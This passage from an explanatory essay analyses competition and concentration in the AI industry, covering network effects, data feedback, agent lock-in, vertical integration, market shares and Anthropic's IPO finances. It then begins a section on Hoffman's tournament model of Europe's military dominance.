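A ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins ChatGPT, so Korinek and Vipra judge that network effects are much weaker for AI models than for digital platforms. In the earlier worked example, the network benefit b is small relative to differences in taste t, so an early lead in users does not grow by itself.

An indirect network effect could develop if outside firms build products that work with only one model. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2023 by letting users create custom versions of ChatGPT, and users soon made more than a hundred thousand. But a custom version consists mainly of written instructions and uploaded files, which its creator can reuse with other models, so moving one takes far less work than rewriting a phone app for Windows Phone did.

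Habit may protect a leader even without a network effect. In late 2024 OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its competitors, although several had models of similar quality. Korinek and Vipra think user inertia makes it much harder for rivals to attract customers. Flat monthly subscriptions also discourage switching, because someone who already pays for one service has to pay full price for a second to try it properly. OpenAI's lead could also reflect a better-known brand or a better product around the model, so it doesn't show how strong inertia is.

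Businesses can more easily use competing models at the same time. Cursor, a program that helps people write code, combines models from several developers. Its users can benefit from a new model without changing programs, and a developer whose model falls behind can quickly lose their business.

### When data helps the leader

How much a data feedback loop helps the leader depends on how much each additional piece of data is worth.

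Suppose two products' error rates halve each time their data quadruples. The leader has 100 million conversations and makes errors 1% of the time, while its rival has 25 million and makes errors 2% of the time. The leader also collects data four times as fast, so by the time it has 400 million conversations and a 0.5% error rate, the rival has 100 million and a 1% error rate. The leader still makes errors half as often, but the gap has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.5, so a customer who cares about the number of errors has less reason to prefer it.

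Korinek and Vipra report that the economist Joshua Gans showed data-based learning can even favour the lagging firm if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. They add that conversations with users are not the main source of improvement in AI models. Diminishing returns protect a lagging firm less in markets where customers reward the best performer almost regardless of how small its lead is. A trading firm, for example, might pay a great deal for the slightly better of two forecasts.

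Gans (2024) argues in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that whether market power lasts depends largely on whether firms can trade data. A leader's large user base gives it less of an advantage if rivals can buy similar data. He also distinguishes training data, which developers use to build a model, from input data, such as a patient's medical history, which the model needs to handle a particular case. In Korinek and Vipra's summary, training data mainly affects whether firms can enter a market, while input data affects the cost and quality of what they offer after they enter.

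Researchers disagree about how hard training data is to get. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that developers can obtain enough from open sources and commercial data markets. But websites have become less open. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Such blocking hinders a newcomer more than a firm that copied the sites earlier. Developers can partly replace the blocked material with synthetic data generated by models, but this takes more computing.

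*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that controlling where new data comes from may matter more than owning an old collection of it, with Google's search monopoly as the main case. The owner of a popular search engine sees what people ask and which answers they choose, and a rival without users cannot collect the same information. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) presents a model in which raw data is of little use to a firm without sufficiently good AI, so better AI benefits data-rich firms most. In the same model, access to data that someone else has already processed instead lets firms with weaker AI compete.

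### A simulation with one winner

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines data feedback with a second force, the speed at which a model loses value when rivals improve. The simulation starts with four equal developers. Customers respond strongly to quality, so at equal prices a developer whose model is 10% more capable than the other three gets about 30% of the market instead of 25%. Every model loses about 23% of its value each year as technology advances, and a model that has fallen behind loses more, about 40% when the leader's model is a third more capable.

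More customers also bring more data, which helps a developer improve its model, but old data gradually becomes useless. The outcome depends on the rate at which a developer turns use into helpful data, divided by the rate at which that data goes out of date. If one of four firms starts with 10% more data and this ratio is below about 1.5, its advantage fades and all four end up with equal shares. Above 1.5, the advantage grows until the firm has the whole market.

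Nobody has measured this ratio for the real industry. Zhang and Zhang set it to 1.2 in their standard case, deliberately below the threshold. They checked their results with 500 simulations that varied the parameters randomly, but the ratio varied by at most 20% either way and so never exceeded 1.44. The test therefore could not show how often data feedback would produce a monopoly.

One firm can take over even at the standard ratio. In another simulation, a developer permanently raises the share of revenue it spends on research by half, and within five years it has almost the entire market. This result depends heavily on the other three developers not responding. Zhang and Zhang calculate that the others could hold their position by spending about 1.7 times as much as before, and real companies with access to investors would probably try.

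The theory also has internal problems. Zhang and Zhang's algebra treats the extra loss of value for laggards as a force that narrows the gap between firms, but by their own formula it widens the gap, and in the simulation it helps drive laggards out. With the parameters they chose, the same formula gives a normal yearly loss of value of over 35%, not 23%. The simulation therefore helps show how two forces could reinforce each other, but it is poor evidence that AI will have one winner. It also gives leaders little security, since a leader that stops doing research loses nearly all its customers within three years.

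### Models that help build their successors

AI research has a feedback loop that the smartphone market lacks. A developer with a better model can use it to write code and run experiments, and so may finish the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra point out that this could widen a lead with each generation, unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly. The advantage wouldn't depend on how many customers the developer has, since it could use the model internally without releasing it.

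Selling the model weakens the loop, because rivals can then use it in their own research. A developer that keeps its best model private for a year gets a year's head start but gives up a year of sales. So this loop may create the largest lead for a company that can afford to delay selling its best model.

### What a customer learns about one model

Companies that build products on a particular model may be tied to it even if no consumer is. They learn which instructions work, where the model makes mistakes and how to test it. Some of that experience is useless with another developer's model, which creates a switching cost.

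*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects a developer's decision to share information and tools. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but can also help customers adapt a rival's model later. In the paper's theoretical model, an established developer chooses its fee and how open to be, a customer builds a product, and a competitor arrives in the second period.

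The main result is that the established developer's openness falls and then rises as experience with its model becomes more valuable to customers. In a simplified example, adapting an unfamiliar model costs a customer $1 million, and the developer's published tools could cut the cost of adapting a rival's model by up to $500,000. If experience with the current model saves the customer only $100,000 on the next version, the developer would have to withhold almost all its tools to keep the customer. It may do better to publish them all, charge a high fee now and let the customer leave. If experience saves $200,000, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the developer publishes only tools that save the customer less than $200,000 on a rival's model. If experience saves $400,000, the developer can publish much more without losing the customer.

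In the last case the developer also lowers its fee, because a customer who uses the model more now gains more experience with it and finds switching later less attractive. A generous and cheap developer can therefore be harder to leave than a restrictive one. Xu and colleagues find that a law requiring full openness could backfire here, because a developer that can no longer expect to keep the customer has no reason to charge a low fee, and the higher fee may discourage the customer from adapting the model at all. This problem can disappear if experience carries over to other models.

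These results come from a setting with one customer, two developers and models of fixed quality. Real developers release better models every few months, and a large enough improvement could outweigh years of experience with the old one. Companies that already test several models side by side also have less to relearn when they switch.

### Why personal agents may be harder to leave

The best current argument for lock-in concerns personal agents, AI systems that send emails, buy things or make reservations on a user's behalf. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released such products for consumers since mid-2026. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned in its November 2026 report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* that agents could concentrate market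 and political power in a few companies.

People can switch between language models fairly easily. But as von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, an agent that knows a person's preferences and has access to their bank, calendar and email is much harder to replace. If setting up a new agent takes five hours and the user values each hour at $20, switching costs them $100. A rival worth $3 more a month would take almost three years to make up for that.

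Partnerships could also give agents the indirect network effect that language models lack. A restaurant chain or airline has more reason to connect its booking system to an agent with many users, and each new connection makes that agent more useful. If most people each rely on only one agent, businesses will have to deal with every major agent to reach all their customers, much as app developers do with Apple and Google. Each agent's owner could then charge businesses high commissions.

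Bundling helps companies that already own popular products. Google can build its agent into Search and Android, Meta into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft into Office. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products connected to the companies' assistants or other services. If an employer can give an office worker its software supplier's agent for $3 a month, an independent agent that costs $20 has to be worth $17 a month more, so being slightly better isn't enough. The software supplier may also refuse to let the independent agent read documents or send messages.

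Several things could make it easier to switch agents. Much of the information an agent has about its user comes from emails, calendars and past purchases, and a new agent could read these if the user gives it access. If that cuts the setup time from five hours to 30 minutes, the benefit of switching to the rival in the earlier example outweighs the effort after just over three months. Common interfaces also help. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 and other large developers later adopted, lets a business connect its service to many agents in the same way. An agent that can use an ordinary website may not need a special connection, unless the website blocks it.

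European data protection law gives people a right to transfer personal data they have provided to a company, but this right generally doesn't cover what the company has inferred from that data. An agent's conclusions about a person's tastes could therefore stay with the old supplier even if the person can transfer the messages they were based on.

Easy switching between models does not make it easy to switch between agents. It may even strengthen the company that owns an agent, which can replace one developer's model with a cheaper one and keep its users. Model developers could therefore keep competing while a few companies control access to customers.

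Von Thun concedes that the market for agents is still competitive, and the products are too new to show how many people will switch suppliers. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) expects existing platform companies to control the first successful agents, partly because users find familiar suppliers convenient and partly because these companies can buy or obstruct challengers. But it also describes agents as a major opportunity to replace today's platform leaders. For example, a newcomer could become the main way people shop online without building a shop or a search engine. Newcomers have room because most people have not yet chosen a personal agent, just as most had not yet chosen a smartphone in 2008.

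### Dominance through chips, cloud and distribution

A company can also come to dominate AI by owning what developers need to build a model or reach customers. Economists call a firm vertically integrated when it operates at several stages of production. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres, trains models and puts them into products that people already use. This can give it an advantage even if its model is no better than others and users don't benefit from other people using it.

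Part of an integrated company's advantage comes from lower costs. When separate companies supply the computing and the model, each adds a profit margin, while an integrated company can add just one and charge less. Customers benefit from the lower price, but an independent developer may find it hard to match.

Integrated companies can also disadvantage rivals on purpose. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider as a result of its investment in the company. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was developing competing models, could use this position against OpenAI. They also noted that companies with large collections of online data were using the data for their own models while restricting other developers' access. OpenAI has since bought computing from several other suppliers, so such dependence need not last.

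Developers can be in the same position towards their customers. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes companies that supply models to application makers, sell competing applications, and can cut off access whenever they like. For instance, a company that makes a coding tool with Anthropic's model competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Even without cutting off a competitor, a supplier might give its own application early access to a new model, which could be enough to win customers.

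Excluding a competitor has a cost, however. Suppose a cloud company spends $1 to answer a request and charges an independent developer $1.50 for the computing. If the company's own AI service takes the developer's customer by charging $1.40, the company earns 40 cents instead of 50. It therefore earns less unless it can raise the price later or profit from selling the customer something else. A cloud company may prefer to supply competing developers for years, then change its policy when its own model becomes good enough to earn more.

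In Xu and colleagues' theoretical model, a merger between an AI developer and the company adapting its model can help or hurt customers. The two no longer charge each other a fee, so they invest more in the product. But they also commit to one AI model and may miss a competitor's that would be cheaper to adapt. Customers gain if experience with a particular AI model is valuable enough, and can lose if it isn't.

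Integration gives a company more power when others can't get the same inputs elsewhere. A developer that loses one cloud supplier can move to another if there is spare capacity. But if only one company makes a chip that every frontier developer needs, that company can decide who competes, even if it has no good model of its own.

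## How concentrated is the AI industry now?

A few companies lead at every stage of AI production, but some would be much harder to replace than others. The supply chain begins with machines for making chips and runs through chip factories, AI chips, data centres and models to the products that people and businesses use. No single organisation measures all of it, so the table combines estimates from the market-research firms TrendForce, Synergy Research Group and Similarweb, the research group Epoch AI, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*.

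| Layer | Leader's share | Date and source | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 2026, no rival sells them | Steady |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, about 70% | Q2 2025, TrendForce | Up from 62% a year earlier |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, about 85% together | 2026, Rhodium Group | Unclear |
| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia, about 60% | Early 2026, Epoch AI | Unclear |
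| Cloud services | Amazon, 29% | Q3 2025, Synergy | Down from 31% a year earlier |
| Consumer assistants, by web visits | ChatGPT, about 65% | January 2026, Similarweb | Down from 87% a year earlier |
| Business spending on access to models | Anthropic, 40% | 2025, Menlo Ventures | Up from 24% a year earlier |

Several of these figures are about a year old, and they measure different things. Counts of web visits, for instance, leave out phone apps and the AI answers in Google Search.

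### Chips and data centres

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The largest buyer of these machines is Taiwan's TSMC, which makes advanced chips for other companies. Samsung and Intel do too, but in much smaller numbers. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. Almost all of this memory comes from two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron.

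Nvidia faces competition from Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips, use them in their data centres and rent them to other developers. But TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's chips and the most advanced of Google's and Amazon's, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 62% of the cloud market, which includes ordinary storage and websites as well as AI. AI computing may be somewhat more concentrated. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said three companies control two-thirds of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

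### A lead that lasts seven weeks

Leadership changes fastest among models. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Many large companies take longer than that to approve a new supplier, so a developer can lose the lead before gaining many customers from it.

Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, trailed the overall frontier by about four months. A developer with a new capability can therefore expect customers to have no free alternative for a few months, although another closed model will often match it sooner.

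Test scores may understate the lag, because a model can score well on standard tests and still be less reliable in long, unfamiliar tasks. The lag might grow if the leading developers found a way to stop distillation, in which some open-weight developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Rhodium Group notes that it is hard to tell how much Chinese progress depends on distillation and on access to American chips.

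Prices for a fixed level of AI capability have fallen fast. Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that the price of matching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. At the median rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost 2 cents in a year. Customers' bills have not fallen in the same way, because customers move to newer models and give them longer tasks.

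Lower prices for using AI don't make it cheaper to compete at the frontier. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites an August chart from Citadel Securities showing that the price per token (the unit of text a model processes) is falling while the computing needed to run AI is becoming more expensive. Developers can make up for this only if usage grows faster than prices drop.

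### What business customers buy

The most quoted figure on business use of AI is that three providers receive 88% of spending. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, trace it to a Menlo Ventures survey of 495 American enterprises. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which ranks first in the survey with 40%, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. The survey covers only spending on direct access to models through programming interfaces, not chatbot subscriptions, and it leaves out customers outside the United States.

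Enterprise Technology Research surveyed 200 companies in September 2026 and found that open-weight models handled more than a third of their tokens, up from 23% a year earlier, Bloomberg Opinion reports. The companies expected that share to reach 41% within another year.

Both surveys could be right, because one measures dollars and the other measures tokens. If open-weight models process 35% of a company's tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they account for only about 5% of its spending. Many firms divide work this way. According to Rhodium Group, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending engineers' requests to cheap Chinese models by default and saving frontier models for harder work such as planning.

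Large customers can also build their own AI systems. Microsoft and Meta, both major buyers of Anthropic's Claude, reduced their internal use of it over the past year in favour of their own systems. These cuts matter to Anthropic because its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

### Revenue and spending

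Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, reported revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*). American rules require the annual accounts in such a filing to be audited, but half-year figures are normally unaudited. The $16.8 billion that Anthropic gave investors for the third quarter is also unaudited.

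The third-quarter figure implies that revenue grew about 45% from the previous quarter, down from roughly 140% growth in the second quarter. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but each further quarter would require many more billions in new sales.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so it has published no comparable accounts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that he expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above actual revenue for the year. Many newer press figures come from unnamed sources. Nobody outside the two companies can yet say with confidence which earns more, or by how much.

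Most of Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came from an accounting rule rather than the cost of running the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of it came from notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares. These instruments became worth more as Anthropic's estimated value rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The operating loss for the half was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion.

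Computing is Anthropic's largest cost, at $8.95 billion in the half-year. That was 55% of its revenue, compared with twice its revenue a year earlier. Anthropic may therefore have begun to benefit from the economies of scale described in the previous section, at least while its sales grow this quickly.

Planned spending is far larger. Bloomberg Opinion expects OpenAI and Anthropic to spend a combined $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing by the end of 2030. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that US data-centre spending would total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of national output a year, compared with 2.24% for railway construction from 1870 to 1890 (Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*). These estimates hold only if companies finish projects they have so far only announced.

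### Why the leader changes but the group stays small

The lead in AI changes often, but mostly among the same few developers, so these changes don't necessarily mean the market is open. Menlo's surveys show that a change of leader can leave concentration almost unchanged. In 2023 OpenAI had 50% of business spending on model access, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. The squares of those shares add up to 2,693, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was at least that high. By 2025 Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the leader, and the sum for the same three companies was 2,770. Both figures are well above 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration.

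Rapid turnover among the best models may discourage newcomers. A company that spends several billion dollars to match today's best model can expect a competitor to overtake it within weeks, and then has to spend again. Established developers can pay for the next attempt from existing sales or from investors who know them. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale in November (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Among its rivals, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion and SpaceX had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease AI hardware, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

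Suppliers earn money whichever developer is ahead. If Google's model overtakes OpenAI's, TSMC still makes chips for both, and a cloud company that sells access to several models keeps its customer. Bloomberg Opinion argues that this is shifting power to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, reached a similar conclusion before most of the recent growth. He identified four areas where established companies can hold back challengers (computing, data, access to models and product distribution) and expected the industry to become less competitive over time.

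Corrigan's forecast has not straightforwardly come true for AI models. Anthropic, founded in 2021, overtook far larger firms in business sales, but it used those firms' money and computers to do so.

### Suppliers that are also owners

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares. The two companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and offer competing AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

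Anthropic buys computing from companies that also invest in it. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud. Anthropic has also promised Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, over seven to ten years. Reports of its total computing commitments range from Daily Sabah's "more than $500 billion" with six partners to nearly $900 billion in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, TSMC, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Micron, which all supply computing or the parts for it, also bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public sale.

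Anthropic also increasingly reaches customers through these partners. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026)).

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google's influence comes from contracts and from the difficulty of moving so much work elsewhere.

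Part-ownership can still weaken competition. Suppose Amazon could take business from Anthropic that is worth $100 million in profit to either company. Amazon would lose $14.7 million through its stake in Anthropic, so it would gain only $85.3 million. The stake therefore slightly reduces Amazon's incentive to compete. Amazon would also lose some cloud sales to Anthropic, which would reduce its gain further.

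Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI, about 27%, with rights to use its technology until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, cites emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In them, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, doubted that a breakthrough was near but feared that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and produce a major innovation there. Sharma infers that Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business, and wants regulators to make the companies unwind such stakes. The article is advocacy, but the emails support its claim about why Microsoft invested.

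### What regulators have examined

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff had used the agency's power to demand internal documents. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to share in revenue or equity, some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and promises that the developers would spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services.

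The report raised concerns that other developers might struggle to get computing power and skilled engineers, that the partners might find it expensive to change cloud suppliers, and that the investors might see technical and commercial information that their competitors could not. It described these as possible effects and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Some of its evidence is out of date because both developers now buy from several clouds, but Anthropic's commitments to those clouds have also grown much larger.

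Enforcement since then has been piecemeal. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. In December 2025 the European Commission opened one case on whether Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp and another on Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Sharma refers to reported US Federal Trade Commission scrutiny of Microsoft's AI and cloud practices.

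American agencies have also looked at licence-and-hire deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, which can remove an independent competitor while avoiding an ordinary merger review. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) lists several later ones, including Google's $2.4 billion arrangement with the coding company Windsurf and Nvidia's $20 billion licence from the chip designer Groq.

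### What a bust could do

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust in investment could make dominant firms more powerful by letting them absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first.

The railway comparison is a serious one because the United States had three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896, with spending reaching nearly 5% of national output at the peak in the early 1870s (Fortune (2026)). An AI developer could, for example, earn $20 billion a year but owe $30 billion under computing contracts. Investors would cover the difference as long as they expected growth. If they stopped, the developer would have to sell itself or its assets at a time when few companies had cash. The likely buyers would be companies with profits from search, advertising or cloud services. Anthropic says in its filing that many of its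 commitments are non-cancelable or require payment regardless of how much it uses.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* adds that an AI bust may not spread the benefits of the investment as earlier busts did. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new internet companies could use cheap fibre-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. AI chips lose value much faster than cable, and much of today's infrastructure belongs to companies rich enough to keep it. Open-weight models could be an exception, since anyone can keep using them after their developers fail.

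But a bust would hurt the likely buyers too. Cloud companies have invested billions in AI developers and in data centres to serve them. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Some developers could also survive on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, and its founders' votes would make a hostile takeover very difficult. Wheeler's warning therefore applies most strongly to smaller developers and cloud start-ups. The hiring deals show that large companies could absorb some of these smaller firms even during a boom.

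### The United States, China and everyone else

The United States had 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Rhodium Group. The American lead over China has probably widened since, because American companies outspent Chinese ones on data centres by ten to one in 2025, up from five to one in 2022 and 2023.

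China's main shortage is chips. TSMC has over 11 times as much capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres as Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, have for 7-nanometre chips. Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and somewhat more than 6 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, depending on how many processors work and how much capacity goes to them. China may also lack the memory to complete that many. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. China has plenty of electricity, with enough by 2030 to run data centres equivalent to 110 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, even with its less efficient chips.

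Chinese toolmakers are catching up in some areas. Foreign firms still have about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment, but sales by the five largest foreign firms are falling 3% a year, while sales by the top five Chinese firms are growing 36% a year. If those rates applied to all suppliers, Chinese firms would have almost half the market in three years. But they have not replaced ASML's most advanced machines, so a larger share of other equipment would not be enough for China to make the best chips.

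Models are much more evenly divided. The United States released 45 notable models in 2025 and China 31, and no other country reached ten. Every model that has advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. In 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and American developers for 31%. Downloads bring in little money and some may be automatic repeats, so they indicate developers' interest better than commercial strength.

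Countries other than the two leaders are weak in models and computing but hold some of the inputs that would be hardest to replace. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, and Japan makes essential equipment and materials. Their governments could withhold these inputs, but having them is not enough for any of these countries to train a frontier model on its own.

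More computing capacity is coming to other countries. Projects announced in India since 2025 would add almost 20 gigawatts if companies completed them all. But a country that hosts a data centre may not control it. American cloud companies are building many of the new sites abroad, and the host country may still depend on a foreign owner, foreign chips and another government's export rules.

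## How did Western states come to dominate militarily?

If military power can be winner-take-all, the largest example is Europe's expansion. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman estimates that Europeans and their descendants controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun, and 84% by 1914. Western Europe had been poor and weak a thousand years earlier.

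Both figures include Europe itself, which is about 8% of the world's land outside Antarctica, and former colonies such as the United States, as well as colonies. Hoffman took them from an older history by David Fieldhouse, who gave no source, and then tried to reproduce them. He got 83% to 84.4% for 1914, but anything from 36% to 51% for 1800, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Siberia was counted as under their control. He kept the lower figure of 35%. Most European territory outside Europe in 1800 was in those two regions, while China, Japan, Persia and the Ottoman Empire were still independent. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of Hoffman's book, Turchin argues that by 1914 China and the Ottoman Empire were no longer truly independent, though neither was a colony.

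### A tournament between rulers

Europeans relied heavily on gunpowder weapons, but these came from China, and other states also used them well. In the late fourteenth century, about 200 years before European armies did so, Chinese infantry practised volley fire, in which one row shoots while others reload. The Ottomans made excellent cannon in the early 1500s. But by the late 1600s Chinese, Japanese and Ottoman forces had all fallen behind those of western Europe.

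Hoffman argues that Europe's rulers competed in a tournament, a kind of competition in which the hope of a prize can draw enormous effort from all the contestants. He finds the common explanation, that European states competed with one another, incomplete. European farmers competed too, yet their productivity hardly grew. Eighteenth-century India had constant wars and rulers who quickly adopted new weapons, but most of the innovations came from the West.

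In his model, two rulers can fight for a prize worth P, which might be territory, trade or glory. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and a way of funding it, and then chooses an amount of military effort, z. Each unit of effort costs the first ruler c1 and the second c2. These costs include political trouble as well as money, so a ruler whose nobles resist taxation has a high c. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of total effort, as in the earlier contest formula with m = 1. The first ruler therefore expects to gain

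P·z1/(z1 + z2) − c1·z1 − b.

Each ruler adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. The first ruler reaches that point when P·z2/(z1 + z2)² = c1, and the second when P·z1/(z1 + z2)² = c2. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives total effort:

z1 + z2 = P/(c1 + c2).

The first ruler wins with probability c2/(c1 + c2), so the ruler with lower costs is more likely to win. The first ruler's expected gain is P·(c2/(c1 + c2))² − b. A ruler who expects a loss stays out, and the other takes the prize unopposed. The table shows the outcomes when b is 10.

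| Situation | P | c1 | c2 | Total effort if both fight | Second ruler's expected gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, cheap taxation | 100 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 15 | War with heavy spending |
| Unequal rivals | 100 | 1 | 3 | 25 | −3.75 | No war |
| Equal rivals, costly taxation | 100 | 3 | 3 | 16.7 | 15 | War with light spending |
| Equal rivals, small prize | 30 | 1 | 1 | 15 | −2.5 | No war |

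Rulers learn from war, so spending on it improves military technology. In the model, each unit of effort is another chance to find a better weapon, tactic or method of supply, and both sides can use the best discovery in the next war. Progress therefore depends on the two sides' total effort, whoever wins. Progress slows as a technology approaches the limits of existing knowledge. Gunpowder weapons were new and had much room for improvement, whereas people had been refining mounted archery for many centuries.

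Only the case in the first row of the table leads to rapid improvement, and even then the rulers must fight often, use gunpowder and be able to copy one another. Western Europe met these conditions for centuries. Hoffman estimates that the rate of successful fire per French infantryman rose about tenfold between 1600 and 1750, or 1.5% a year, while productivity in most other work was almost flat.

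China's emperors had so many more resources than most of their neighbours that few rulers would challenge them, as in the second row. Their most persistent enemies were nomads from the steppe, and muskets and cannon had limited use against fast-moving horsemen. Parrott and Ágoston (2025) point out in *Introduction to volume III* of *The Cambridge History of War* that Chinese officials understood this and chose their weapons accordingly. Chinese taxes were also low. Hoffman puts them at roughly 8 grams of silver per person in 1776, compared with about 180 in England.

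Until about 1600, evenly matched warlords in Japan fought often and quickly mastered the musket. Then the Tokugawa family defeated its rivals, and with nobody left to fight, it had little reason to keep improving its weapons. The Ottomans had strong enemies and fought them constantly, but local elites kept much of the tax revenue, which made military effort expensive, as in the third row. The Ottomans also spent heavily on cavalry and galleys, older technologies that had less room to improve.

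The model's main weakness is that nobody can measure P or c directly. Hoffman infers them from evidence such as taxes and the frequency of war, which partly resulted from the rivalry he wants to explain. The model also takes Europe's division into rival states as given. Hoffman attributes that division to political history, including the long period without strong states after the fall of Rome. He thinks if Charlemagne's heirs had not fought one another and the Mongols had not conquered China, China might have conquered the world instead.

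### The military revolution and its critics

Many historians explain Europe's rise by a "military revolution". Michael Roberts, who proposed the idea in 1955, argued that between 1560 and 1660 infantry firearms led rulers to raise larger, better-drilled armies, and that paying for these armies created the modern centralised state. Geoffrey Parker revised the theory in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (1976) and later work, giving artillery a larger role. Cannon could knock down tall medieval walls, so engineers built low, thick ones with projecting bastions, from which defenders could fire along the walls at attackers. Capturing such a fortress took a bigger army and a longer siege, and both sides needed more tax revenue.

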